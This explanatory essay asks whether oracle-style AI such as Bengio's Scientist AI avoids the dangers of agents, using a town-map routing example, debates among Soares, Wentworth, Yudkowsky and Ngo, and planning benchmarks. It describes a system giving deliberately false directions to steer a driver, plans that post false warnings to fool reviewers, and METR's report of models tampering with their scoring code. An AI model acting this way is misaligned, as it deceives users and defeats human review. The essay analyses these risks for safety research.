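A single reply can also involve both answering and acting. A chat assistant with access to a traffic service might look up the street from C to B, read that it is closed, and check the street from A to B before displaying the route A-B-F. The user sees an answer, but to produce it the assistant acted, observed the results and chose again, pursuing a goal that lasted a few seconds. The assistant only barely fits the definition of an agent used here, and its actions changed almost nothing outside the conversation.

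### Why the answerer has to be consulted again

A user often can't avoid the loop by asking for a complete plan at the start. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has used chess to explain why. No oracle can tell a player before the game which moves to make, because the right moves depend on the opponent's replies. A complete plan would need an answer to every possible reply. If the opponent has 30 legal moves each time and the game lasts 40 moves, the plan would have to cover 30⁴⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, sequences of replies, while a player who consults the oracle during the game needs only 40 answers.

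Soares regards a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan. In a board game, the instruction "look at the board and think again" replaces the whole tree of prepared answers. Writing out a plan for every outcome is even harder in scientific research, because a surprising experiment may require new concepts. The oracle would have to work out the right concepts in advance for many results that never occur.

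On Soares's account, an oracle asked for a plan of this kind can give one of four responses:

- It finds no plan.
- It runs out of time or memory.
- It gives a plan that includes running some other reasoner.
- It asks for observations as they come in and gives one action at a time.

The first two cases are useless. In the third, people have to be able to trust the other reasoner, and in the fourth they have to trust the oracle at every step, much as they would have to trust an agent.

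Some plans are short enough to state in advance. On the town map, "Go to C; take the street to B if it is open, and otherwise go through D" works whether or not the street is closed. A good coach could probably write instructions that beat one particular weak player. Against a strong player, the coach might look for a line of play in which the opponent has only one sensible reply to each move. But even if each reply is 98% predictable, a line with 40 replies goes as planned only about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). Soares also left open whether a cure for cancer might be found by rapid trial and error, a procedure that would be easy to describe beforehand. So his argument applies to tasks with many surprises that call for different responses, but it doesn't show that every useful plan has to handle such surprises.

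A person can still review each move the oracle recommends before making it on the board. This is a real safeguard if she can tell a bad move from a good one. If she can't, and plays whatever the oracle recommends, she is only carrying out its choices.

### Where the agency lies

In the van's loop, only the whole system meets the definition of an agent. The model compares routes but can't move anything, and the scaffold that moves the van can't find a route around a barrier.

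We can see what each part contributes by replacing it. If a printed table of routes replaces the model, the loop still runs, but it fails at the first road closure. If an obedient human driver replaces the scaffold, the van takes the same streets. The driver has her own goals and could refuse an instruction, but her goals don't affect the route as long as she obeys. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues do not consider a language model trained only to predict text to be goal-directed in itself, but a scaffold can use it in a goal-directed way by putting a goal in the prompt and treating the continuation as what a person with that goal would have written.

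A powerful agent is dangerous because it selects its outputs for their effects, so it will change them if people respond differently. An ideal oracle selects its answers because they are true, regardless of what people do with them. Calling an oracle an agent just because someone acts on its answers loses this useful distinction.

A driver who always takes the street that the system did not recommend could help distinguish an oracle from a system that selects its outputs to get her to F quickly. Suppose the system has learned her habit, and she asks at A, and again if she reaches C, which street is on the quickest route to F. An oracle should answer "C" at A, so she will go to B and arrive in six minutes. The other system should answer "B" at A, so that she goes to C, and then "D" at C, so that she goes to B. She will arrive in five minutes after two false answers.

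In the van's loop, a model that gives honest answers can still be part of an agent, but the agent's goal is then in the scaffold, where people can read and change it. If the model itself favoured routes through B, the goal stored there would no longer describe everything the system was pursuing. Querying such a model at every corner would also give its bias more chances to affect the route.

Even a model without any such bias can make someone else's agent more capable. A simple program that can drive down a named street but can't plan a route can query a planner, and it will then cross town as well as the planner's routes allow. Some people therefore worry that building better planners, even passive ones, makes dangerous agents easier to build. Improving a planner from below human level to human level might even help an agent that plans badly more than it helps people, who can already plan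 that well. People can also use the planner to check what an agent proposes, which partly offsets this risk. The worry also assumes that agents start out as poor planners, but an agent built from a language model and a scaffold already contains a planner.

### Answers that change the traffic

Gwern points out that drivers follow directions from Google Maps and Waze, so these programs change the traffic they describe. People in Los Angeles and elsewhere have often accused them of worsening congestion. Those accusations don't establish how often this happens, but a small change to the town map shows how correct advice could cause it.

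Suppose 800 cars go from A to F every morning. The streets from A to C and from B to F are narrow, and each takes one minute for every 100 cars that use it. The street from A to B and the whole stretch from C through D to F each take 10 minutes regardless of traffic. While the street from C to B is closed, the cars split evenly between the two remaining routes, and everyone takes 4 + 10 = 14 minutes.

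Then the street from C to B opens, which takes one minute to drive. Going through C is now always the quicker way to B, because it takes at most 8 + 1 = 9 minutes instead of 10. For the same reason, going through B is always the quicker way from C to F. A program that gives each driver the best individual route sends all 800 cars along A-C-B-F, and the trip takes 8 + 1 + 8 = 17 minutes. No driver could do better by ignoring the advice, yet everyone arrives three minutes later than when the street was closed, a result known as Braess's paradox.

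A program that advises a town can have a large effect on it without aiming to, as a broken traffic light can, so influence alone doesn't make the program an agent. If developers train the program on the results of its advice, however, it could learn to aim for particular effects. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for accurate predictions over the long term could earn more reward by making the world more predictable.

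Some predictions also make themselves true. Suppose it has snowed, and the street from C to B stays passable only if enough cars drive over it. If the program predicts that the street will be passable, drivers will use it and keep it clear. If it predicts that the street will be blocked, they will stay away and the snow will block it. Either prediction would turn out accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the program should make. Bengio and colleagues worry that a predictive system could in effect choose between such futures.

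### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio and colleagues want to build *Scientist AI*, a very capable question answerer that lacks what makes an agent dangerous. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome in the world to another. Scientist AI is supposed to have high intelligence, few affordances and no goal-directedness.

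The design has a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that estimates the probability of an answer given a question. It weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is, then averages over the theories. On the town map, it might give a weight of 0.7 to the theory that the street from C to B is open and 0.3 to the theory that it is closed. If asked how likely a driver is to reach F within six minutes, it would output 0.7 for A-C-B-F and 1 for A-B-F.

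Several features are meant to keep goals out:

- Training adjusts the system to fit a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for what its answers bring about.
- The system keeps no memory between queries, so the same question always gets the same answer.
- Each question has only one correct probability, which leaves the system no freedom to choose an answer for its effects.
- Users can ask about an imaginary world in which nobody sees the answer.

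A question has one correct answer only if it makes sense. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both together divided by the probability of X. If a user asks how long the trip takes by the street from D to B, and that street doesn't exist, X has probability zero, so the calculation becomes 0/0 and any answer fits. Bengio and colleagues want to exclude such questions because a hidden goal could influence which answer is chosen.

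They also expect the preference for short theories to work against hidden goals. A theory that needs ten extra bits to encode a hidden goal starts with a weight 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times smaller than the same theory without one. This is reassuring only if the goal doesn't help the theory fit the data. They say the threat needs more research.

A system can avoid self-fulfilling predictions by answering as if nobody will see the answer, but this can make the answer less useful. In the Braess example, it gives the travel time for a town without the advice, which is of little use if 800 drivers are about to follow it. In *The Scientist AI*, a later overview from Bengio's organisation LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues propose asking the system what would happen if it gave each of various possible answers. For the snowy street, it would estimate that the street will be passable if it predicts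 "passable" and blocked if it predicts "blocked". Somebody else could then decide which prediction to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions remains an open problem.

Critics doubt that the system would stay harmless if people asked it for plans. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that a request for a way to cure cancer could produce a list of steps that includes building an agent, and such a plan can be dangerous whatever produced it. Bengio and colleagues partly agree. They write that requests for action plans could bring back some risks of agents, since picking the plans most likely to succeed may resemble maximising a reward. A plan that satisfies a difficult goal may also exploit a loophole in the safety rules. Their main remedy is a second copy of the system that estimates the probability of harm and withholds an answer if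 that probability exceeds some threshold.

Fornasiere and colleagues hope that public users will need only two restrictions, along with a filter for harmful requests. Users could ask only about facts, and couldn't ask how an agent would behave. On the town map, this would rule out "What would a good taxi driver do at C?" But a user could still ask how likely a car is to reach F within four minutes if it goes through B, ask the same about D, and take the better street. A short program could repeat this at every corner. The rule would prevent people from using the system to imitate an expert, but not from planning with it. The harm filter would have to catch any dangerous plans, even though each question might look harmless on its own.

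Bengio made the same point to Wiblin in April 2026, but presented it as an advantage. He said that once an honest predictor exists, one can ask it how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and so "produce a policy out of it". He now plans to use the predictor to monitor other companies' agents first, and then to build an agent this way. Bengio and his critics agree that planning queries can turn Scientist AI into an agent, but disagree about whether that agent would be safe.

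Bengio believes modified training would give the agent the same mathematical guarantees as the predictor. He had not yet published the mathematics for either when he spoke to Wiblin, so outsiders could not check the claim. The guarantee would also cover only harm from goals the AI picked up by accident. On the town map, it would keep a van sent to F from detouring past a shop at B, but it would not stop someone from sending the van to F for a bad reason.

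## Whether hard planning questions need goal-directed systems

A driver who follows the route A-C-B-F risks wasting little more than a minute. A plan to cure cancer might have thousands of steps and require laboratories, money and patients, and its reader may be unable to foresee what would happen if anyone followed it. Some researchers argue that the answers to hard enough planning questions tend to be dangerous, even if the system can only answer questions.

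The argument grew out of conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) organised in late 2021. In the first, a debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested building a general AI system that states plans but never executes them. Yudkowsky thought this would help very little. Raemon, a LessWrong writer who found Yudkowsky's reasons unclear, discussed them with the researcher John Wentworth and published a paraphrase of their conversation as *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*.

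### The argument from the space of plans

Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each one is to work. The argument then has four premises:

1. Nearly all plans fail. Most of those that work gain resources along the way or create something else that pursues the goal, because both help with almost any hard task.
2. Most ways of gaining resources conflict with what people want. "Gain resources" is a short instruction, while a full description of what people care about would be very long, so few plans respect all of it by accident.
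3. A system that ranks plans by their chance of success will therefore put harmful plans near the top.
4. Reviewers may not recognise the harmful plans, and they would have to read a great many before they reached a good one.

Wentworth concludes that the danger comes from the search for a plan that works, whether or not the system ever acts. He uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions by their predicted results, which confused some readers because the word usually refers to a theory in ethics.

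The town map shows why the difficulty of the goal matters. Suppose a driver must reach F within five minutes, and the street from C to B jams on 30% of mornings. A-C-B-F works on the other 70%, and the remaining two routes always take too long. If plans can include messages as well as turns, a plan that starts by posting a false warning about C, so that other drivers stay away, might work on nearly every morning. A system that ranks plans by their chance of success would put that plan first. If the driver had ten minutes, A-B-F would always work, so the false warning would not help.

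Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the same idea in the last of the MIRI conversations. Shah had summarised Yudkowsky's position as the claim that the plan itself is risky, even if no "agent" specifically wanted the goal it serves. Yudkowsky objected to the word "agent", which he would rather drop altogether. But he agreed that having people carry out the plans is not much of an improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world. Plans too weak to have any large effect would be safe, but he thought a system that produced only such plans would be about as useful as a rock.

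### What counts as "most plans"

A navigation app would never propose the false warning, because its plans are all lists of streets. Whether most working plans are harmful therefore depends on what the system can put in a plan.

One commenter on Raemon's post compared two ways of asking for a cancer cure. If the answer has to be a chemical mixture for injection, a power-seeking answer is possible in principle, because the mixture could contain microscopic robots that take over enough of the world to do the research. But such a mixture would need an enormous number of coordinated parts, and a far more common bad answer would be one that kills both the cancer and the patient. If the answer has to be a program running on a server, the program needs money and influence before it can affect a patient, and going on to seek more is a much smaller step.

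Another commenter imagined a computer with unlimited computing power that tries every arrangement of 100 atoms to find one that works as a simple logic gate. This search would be very powerful and could do a lot of useful chemistry. But the simulation contains only the atoms, so the search doesn't score a molecule on what it might do to the people who make it.

These examples are good evidence that the premise doesn't hold for all hard problems. They offer less reassurance about what people will build because, as the first of these commenters noted, a system that can interact with the world more generally is worth more money. Developers therefore have a reason to let plans include messages, purchases and programs.

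The claim that most plans that work involve a goal-seeker also depends on how plans are counted. For every plan of the form "build a powerful goal-seeker and let it cure cancer", there is a longer plan that spells out each step the goal-seeker would have taken. If plans can be any length, which kind is in the majority depends on how much weight long plans are given. A commenter suggested claiming instead that most *simple* plans that work involve a goal-seeker. This version is easier to defend, and it fits Soares's point that a reasoner is a way of compressing a plan.

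The premise about resources is also weaker than it looks. People constantly gain resources, by getting jobs or raising money for hospitals, and usually do so without ruining anyone. One commenter attributed this to people's goals changing as they pursue them. Somebody who spends five minutes cleaning the kitchen has one goal throughout, but somebody looking for a new job may want something different by the time they find one, partly because of how others respond. The goals in a written plan don't change in this way, though the people carrying it out can change theirs.

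### Whether reviewers would notice

Shah agreed that high-impact plans require the reasoning that Yudkowsky found dangerous, but he was more hopeful about people reviewing the plans. A plan that people carry out can cause a catastrophe only if it is complicated enough that they don't realise where it leads. A system needs to be more capable to produce such a plan, and Shah thought people might get the help they needed from AI before then.

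Yudkowsky worried that nobody can check the powerful plans. He gave the example of machinery that places trillions of atoms by following megabytes of instructions. He also complained that optimists are vague about what an AI that "helps people" would do. They picture it giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be, but picture complete recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it would be. Shah agreed that these cases were worth separating, but replied that stories of disaster are vague too, about how people come to build a superintelligence and why it ends up with bad goals.

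A reader can reject "post a false warning about C" at a glance, but would find it harder to reject "post the attached notice about roadworks at C, then drive A-C-B-F", because they would have to find out whether there are any roadworks. A longer plan could contain many such notices.

The commenters on Raemon's post also argued about how much it matters that good plans are rare. One noted that a yes-or-no judgement can at best halve the number of candidates, so picking out one good plan in 100 takes about 7 bits of information (2⁷ = 128), and picking out one in ten billion takes only about 33. The same commenter proposed training a neural network to imitate a reviewer's judgements, then using reinforcement learning to find plans the network approves.

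A critic replied that if one plan in 100 million is good, and assessing each plan takes ten hours, the reviewer will work for about 100,000 years before seeing the first good one. Until then, the network would have no approved plans to learn from. The answer was that reviewers can compare bad plans. In an earlier experiment, people trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by picking, from two attempts, the one that looked more like a backflip, so they didn't have to wait for a successful one. The critic still doubted that this works in general, since anyone can tell when a self-driving car has crashed, but it is very hard to build one that never does.

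Training a system on comparisons between plans helps if a plan that looks slightly better usually is slightly better. That may be true of backflips, but a false warning looks better the more convincing it is, so the training could make plans more deceptive as well as better. Raemon had a similar worry about training an oracle to output only plans that seem reasonable.

A third commenter calculated how a small error rate would affect which plans get approved. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million and approves every good one. If there are 100 harmful plans for each good one, the reviewer approves 10,000 good plans for every harmful one. If there are 10⁵⁰ harmful plans for each good one, the reviewer approves 10⁴⁴ harmful plans for every good one. Nine such reviewers would be enough to reverse the second result, because all nine would wrongly approve a given harmful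 plan only once in 10⁵⁴ cases. But this assumes that their mistakes are independent, and nine people with the same training may all miss the same thing. The figure of 10⁵⁰ is also only an illustration, because nobody has measured the ratio of harmful to good plans for a task like curing cancer.

### Ngo's substitution test

Ngo replied to the post by keeping Wentworth's argument and changing the task. In place of "cure cancer" he put:

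- win a chess game against a grandmaster
- write a Shakespeare-level poem
- solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem connected with prime numbers
- found a billion-dollar company
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the USA
- solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend
- take over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, because programs already beat grandmasters without seizing anything. Ngo thought it very likely fails for the poem and probably fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. So the argument must depend on some fact about the task, and the dialogue doesn't identify that fact or show that curing cancer is one of the dangerous tasks.

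One commenter proposed that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is isolated and easy for a computer, while the Riemann hypothesis is isolated but hard, so a safe system could probably solve it. Starting a billion-dollar company is hard and involves the world at every step. Ngo thought this made sense but asked why the line should fall there rather than at tasks half or ten times as hard.

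Another commenter admitted that nobody knows where the line is but looked for a case definitely over it. A special-purpose program might build a billion-dollar company just by trading shares very well. But if the company has to sell a real product in an established industry, the program must outwit competitors, and a system that can do that could probably work out that it can outwit its owners too. This explains fairly well why dealing with people matters. However, it shows only that the system could think of betraying its owners, and the system might never do so.

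Several people objected that a sufficiently powerful AI would be dangerous even when used for chess. It might drug the grandmaster, or advise the user to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that he suspects the user knows about an affair and loses on purpose. Ngo replied that a highly intelligent and highly agentic system would do undesirable things when given almost any task. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* system able to do each task would be.

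He compared this with human evolution. Humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis because evolution shaped them more for building civilisations than for mathematics. AI systems might gain abilities in the opposite order and do groundbreaking science while still comparatively bad at taking over. A commenter pointed out that humans may have cared less about the Riemann hypothesis, so a fair test would need a history in which solving it was humanity's main goal. We can't run that test, but we can observe the order in which AI systems acquire abilities.

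### Knowledge that does not steer the answer

To cure cancer, a system probably needs to know a lot about the world, including laboratories, companies and perhaps its own hardware. In the 2019 discussion of *Two Small Experiments on GPT-2*, one commenter argued that this knowledge need not make a language model dangerous. Deep Blue compared possible futures, but it chose only among chess moves, so even unlimited computing power would not have made it take over the world. A language model likewise chooses only the next word. It might contain an accurate description of the computer it runs on without ever using that description to choose words that would get it a better computer.

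On the town map, a model might represent the fact that drivers read its answers and then crowd the street from C to B, and it could use that fact to predict the travel time more accurately. It would need a further connection to choose its answer *in order to* keep the street clear. Training on existing text doesn't reward this, because no answer can change that text.

A good counterargument from the discussion is that a model may have to solve the same planning problem as a person to predict what that person will write next. For example, a model must be able to find strong moves to predict a grandmaster's next move well. The model would then be planning as part of its prediction, although the goal would still be the grandmaster's. A more speculative worry is that a model that learns to plan to predict better might start to use that ability for other ends.

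Another commenter argued that most of the danger lies in calculating a plan, because carrying it out would then be only a small step. Someone replied that people have known for decades how to destroy civilisation with nuclear weapons, and nobody has done so. This is a strong point against the idea that a dangerous plan is a disaster in itself. It applies less clearly to Wentworth's argument, which is about plans whose harm reviewers fail to see, because everyone understands what a nuclear war would do.

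### What answers are selected for

Wentworth's list ranks plans by their chance of success, but most language models don't choose their answers on that basis alone. Training may favour answers that resemble human text, are true, please users, or score well on some measure of success. The table shows what each standard could mean for the driver who must reach F within five minutes.

| Answers selected for | Answer this favours | How harm could enter |
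| --- | --- | --- |
| Resemblance to human text | The route people usually recommend, perhaps A-B-F | The model repeats common mistakes or bad advice |
| Truth | The correct chance of success for each plan the user asks about | The user picks the plan with the best chance, which includes the false warning |
| User approval | The plan that looks best to the user | The false warning looks genuine |
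| Measured success | Whatever got earlier drivers to F in time | The false warning works, and the measure doesn't penalise it |

The premise that harmful plans rank highest applies best when plans are ranked by measured success. It can also apply to a truthful system if someone asks it which of all possible plans is most likely to work. Critics raised this difficulty about Scientist AI.

A model first trained to predict text can still produce goal-directed behaviour. The simplest way is to imitate someone who has a goal, such as an experienced taxi dispatcher. A faithful imitation of a decent dispatcher wouldn't give a false warning, but it also wouldn't produce a plan much cleverer than a dispatcher's, so imitation alone may not be enough for the hardest goals.

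A user could instead have the model *predict an action from its outcome*. Given the prompt "At 8:05 she was at F, because at 8:00 she…", the model might continue "took the street to C". This turns a predictor into a planner without further training. But if the prompt puts her at F at 8:03, which is too early for an ordinary drive, the model is likely to continue that she sped or ran a red light. The more unusual the outcome in the prompt, the more unusual the actions that explain it, which is a simple example of Wentworth's point about hard goals.

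Reinforcement learning on the driver's arrival time would strengthen whatever made the driver arrive sooner, including any effect the answer had on other traffic. Such training can create the connection between knowledge and choice that the 2019 commenter thought was missing.

Developers also choose what to score. In a six-month project, they could have a person rate each hour of work by how promising it looks and never reward the final result. Training would then favor work that pleases the rater, and would do much less to favor securing the outcome by any available means. The model's work might also be worse, because good ideas don't always look promising after an hour, and nobody has settled how much worse it would be on hard tasks.

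### Evidence from mathematics and programming

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether difficulty alone makes a plan dangerous. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and people graded them. AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system, solved three problems from the 2024 Olympiad with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

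The Olympiad proofs are evidence against the premise that most solutions to hard problems involve gaining resources, because the problems were hard by human standards and the proofs contain only mathematics. They also give some support to Ngo's guess that the argument fails for the Riemann hypothesis, although Olympiad problems are far easier. They don't show that the models lack goals, since a model may search very hard for a proof and output only the proof.

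The Lean proofs also avoid the problem of reviewers missing something harmful, because the checker accepts or rejects each step regardless of how persuasive it looks. No comparable program can check a plan to cure cancer, because someone has to predict how patients, companies and laboratories will respond. We can therefore infer little from success in mathematics about review for the tasks in the middle of Ngo's list.

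METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that recent frontier models had cheated on some programming and research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored them. This supports the premise that a system working towards success may find methods that its developers didn't want. It is weaker evidence about systems that only answer questions, because the tested models could run code and change files, and didn't need a reviewer to approve a written plan.

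Cheating of this kind also complicates the suggestion that isolated tasks are safe, because a programming task can look isolated while the model can reach the scoring code. The same could happen in chess. Deep Blue had no way to interfere with its opponent, but a chess-playing agent with a computer and a network connection could look for a way into its opponent's computer.

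## How accurately language models answer planning questions

In 2023, language models often failed planning questions that needed only three or four steps, and several studies concluded that they couldn't plan. By 2026, the best models solved about as many competition planning problems as specialised planning software, but they were still inaccurate about real streets.

### Invented doors

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested whether eight models could work out how to get around small imaginary worlds described in words. In one of the simplest, a lobby has doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds 10 dollars, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds 50. The model then learns that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Someone who wants the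 50 dollars should now start with room 1, but a model that repeats the old answer will recommend room 2. GPT-4 averaged 0.60 out of 1 on questions about changed connections, while random guessing on the two-door version would average 0.5.

Longer routes were harder. GPT-4 scored 0.99 when the goal was next to the start, 0.82 when it was two steps away and 0.55 when it was three. The models did worst in worlds made of tightly connected clusters of rooms. They invented doors, took needlessly long routes and walked in circles. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans used a connection that didn't exist. When asked for the shortest path to a room one cluster away, GPT-4 failed all 30 times at its most predictable setting, and adding randomness never raised its success rate above 10%.

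But the models could list the connected rooms correctly when asked. Momennejad and colleagues suggested that models lack a *cognitive map*, a world model of the rooms, and answer simple questions correctly by reusing routes given in the prompt.

Later evidence makes this explanation less likely for larger models. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models pairs of facts, such as "Alice has a daughter, Beth" and "Beth has a daughter, Carol", and asked about relationships that follow from them. Models with more than about ten billion weights usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. They then replaced a model's internal activity at "Beth" with its activity at "Eve", a name from a different family. The model then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so it had represented the structure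 of the family separately from the names.

The models mostly stored these relationships as separate links and joined them when a question required it. Separate links would be enough to list the doors in an imaginary building, but a model could still make mistakes when joining many of them into a route. Qin and colleagues gave the models only two facts at a time, so their results don't show how well models handle long routes.

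### Stacking blocks under other names

The other influential tests came from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems. Its standard set has 600 problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the model stacks three to five blocks by moving one at a time. Each problem takes between 2 and 16 steps to solve. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that Llama 3.1 405B did best among ordinary chat models, solving 62.6% of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 35.5%.

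PlanBench also contains the same 600 problems with the objects and actions renamed. If we rename the town map in the same way, "You can drive from A to C in one minute" might become "You can smile from qel to vor for one feather", and the question becomes how to reach the last corner for the fewest feathers. The best plan still has three steps and takes five feathers. Renaming doesn't affect a route-finding algorithm, which doesn't use the meanings of the words. A model that relies on what people usually write about driving gets much less help from that writing. Each of the ordinary chat models solved less than 5% of the renamed Blocksworld problems.

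The drop was good evidence that these models depended on familiar wording, but weaker evidence that they had simply recalled their answers to the ordinary problems. Familiar words also make it easier to keep track of what each action does, so a person would probably make more mistakes on the reworded problems too.

OpenAI's o1-preview, which worked through a private chain of thought before answering, did considerably better than earlier models. It solved 97.8% of the standard problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. The renamed version might have been in the training data, so Valmeekam and colleagues made a new one out of random strings, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of that. Its score dropped similarly on 200 problems about delivering packages, from 94% to 52%.

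The model o1-preview did much worse on longer problems. It solved only 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps. Most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. On the standard set, o1-preview took 40 seconds per problem on average, while Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem in about a tenth of a second each.

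### Frontier models and classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) is the most thorough comparison since then. The researchers created 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight areas, using the settings of a 2023 planning competition. Blocksworld problems could have up to 477 blocks, and some problems needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model got a formal description of each problem and one attempt to solve it, without tools. A program called VAL checked whether every action was allowed and whether the plan reached the goal.

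The researchers gave the same problems to *classical planners*, programs that search for a plan using a formal description of the actions. These included LAMA, a common baseline in planning research, and Scorpion Maidu, which won the 2023 competition's track for finding any valid plan. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem.

| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
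| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

These results refute the claim that language models can't plan, at least if planning means producing a valid plan for a fully described problem. They are weaker evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the better planner overall. It solved 11 more problems than Scorpion Maidu in total, but 21 more in a single area, making sandwiches for children with allergies (44 against 23). Without that area, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Scorpion Maidu did much better at coordinating planetary rovers (31 against 16). On the problems most like the route question, delivering packages over a network of roads, Gemini solved 30 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 33.

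Gemini's written reasoning on the renamed problems shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle from its structure, such as one about pushing boxes around a grid, even though every name was random. It did this consistently in four of the eight areas and never in the other four. Recognition seems to explain little of its success, because renaming led it to solve seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the areas it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained the result, we would expect a larger drop in the areas it didn't recognise.

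Other 2025 models remained sensitive to names. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini on Blocksworld and two simple grid tasks, with 250 problems per condition. On Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's success rate was 89% with ordinary names, 56% with random English words and 33% with names chosen to mislead it. o4-mini's rates were 92%, 44% and 40%.

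On one of the grid tasks, the researchers also asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the misleading names stood for. It recovered most of the meanings, and when they rewrote the problems using its translations, it usually planned successfully. So the model had abilities it needed for the task but didn't reliably combine them. Failing a renamed problem therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model relies on recall, since it may have failed because it didn't translate the names first.

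Stronger models have appeared since Gemini 3.1 Pro. *MindTopo* (2026), by Ge, Liu and colleagues, tested models on picture puzzles such as rotating pipes until they all connect. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 4.2% of them and GPT-6 Astra 49.8%. These puzzles are not quite planning queries, because the model sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The model must also read pictures, which may be why Gemini did badly here after doing well with text.

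The models also need far more computing resources than the planners, which use one processor core and usually finish within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. When a classical planner fails, it normally returns no plan, but a model may return one that doesn't work.

### Directions on real streets

Corrêa and colleagues put all the information the model needed into the prompt. People who ask a chat assistant for directions usually don't describe the streets, so the model has to recall them as well as find a route.

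Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs plan paths in the real world?*, tested GPT-4, Gemini and Mistral 7B on six trips from George Mason University in Virginia. Three were drives to a baseball stadium in Washington, a suburban paintball centre and a distant state park. The other three went to places on or near the campus and used landmarks instead of street names. The researchers compared the driving routes with routes from Waze and walked the landmark routes themselves.

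Every driving route had at least four major errors. The directions went the wrong way along motorways, named the wrong exits and left gaps between roads that don't meet. Gemini treated two roads 8.8 miles apart as if one led into the other. On the trip to the paintball centre, for which Waze's route was 30.2 miles long, the gaps totalled 4.2 miles for GPT-4, 28 miles for Gemini and 83.3 miles for Mistral. Mistral's directions ended at an address that doesn't exist, about 50 miles from the real one, and no model's directions reached the state park.

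The landmark routes were somewhat better, and one of Gemini's had no major errors, but the models described landmarks that weren't there. The study covered 18 routes in one area, too few to give a precise error rate, but the errors were so large that a precise rate is hardly needed.

*LimoBench* (2026), by Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, is the closest thing to a retest with current models. It has 82 questions about West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana. The 70 main questions include ten about the road distance between two places. Without tools, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0% on the main questions. Each model answered the ten distance questions three times, and none got more than four of those 30 answers right (13.3%).

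An answer counted as correct only if it was within 1% of the true distance, or 30 metres on a three-kilometre trip, so these scores don't mean that 87% of the models' directions would be wrong. A resident who could easily drive there would probably fail the same test. The models never had to give the turns, so the test can't show whether they still join roads that don't meet. It also covers only one city, and in an early trial two of the models generally located places more accurately in Chicago and New York.

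The researchers asked the models to reason only briefly, which may have hurt their scores. But giving GPT-6 Luna, a small model, much more room to reason raised its overall accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.3%. We would expect this if its main problem was that it didn't know the streets, since a model can't work out the length of a particular street by reasoning.

Earlier models made mistakes even when given the map or the route. In *CartoMapQA* (2025), models read routes from pictures of maps, and their most common error was still joining roads that don't connect. OpenAI's o3 scored above 0.4 on routes of three to five steps, but its score fell quickly on longer ones. In *TurnBack* (2025), models had to reverse a set of directions. Most failed completely on routes of medium complexity, and the same model often gave different answers to the same question.

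### What a map service adds

A chat assistant can avoid most of these errors by calling a map service. Choudhary and colleagues connected models to tools that could look up places, search the area and calculate routes. In their main comparison of models from different companies, accuracy on the 70 main questions rose to between 92.2% and 100%. GPT-6 Luna got all the distance questions right.

To see what such a score shows about planning, we have to know where the streets came from and what found the route.

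| What the model has | Source of the streets | What finds the route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question | Its training | The model |
| A map in the prompt | The prompt | The model |
| A map database | The database | The model, unless it writes a program to do so |
| A routing service | The service's map | The service |

In the last case, the model identifies the start and the destination, passes them to the service and reports the result. On the town map, it would send "A" and "F" and get back "A-C-B-F, 5 minutes". The service would have compared the routes, so a perfect score would not show that the model could compare them itself.

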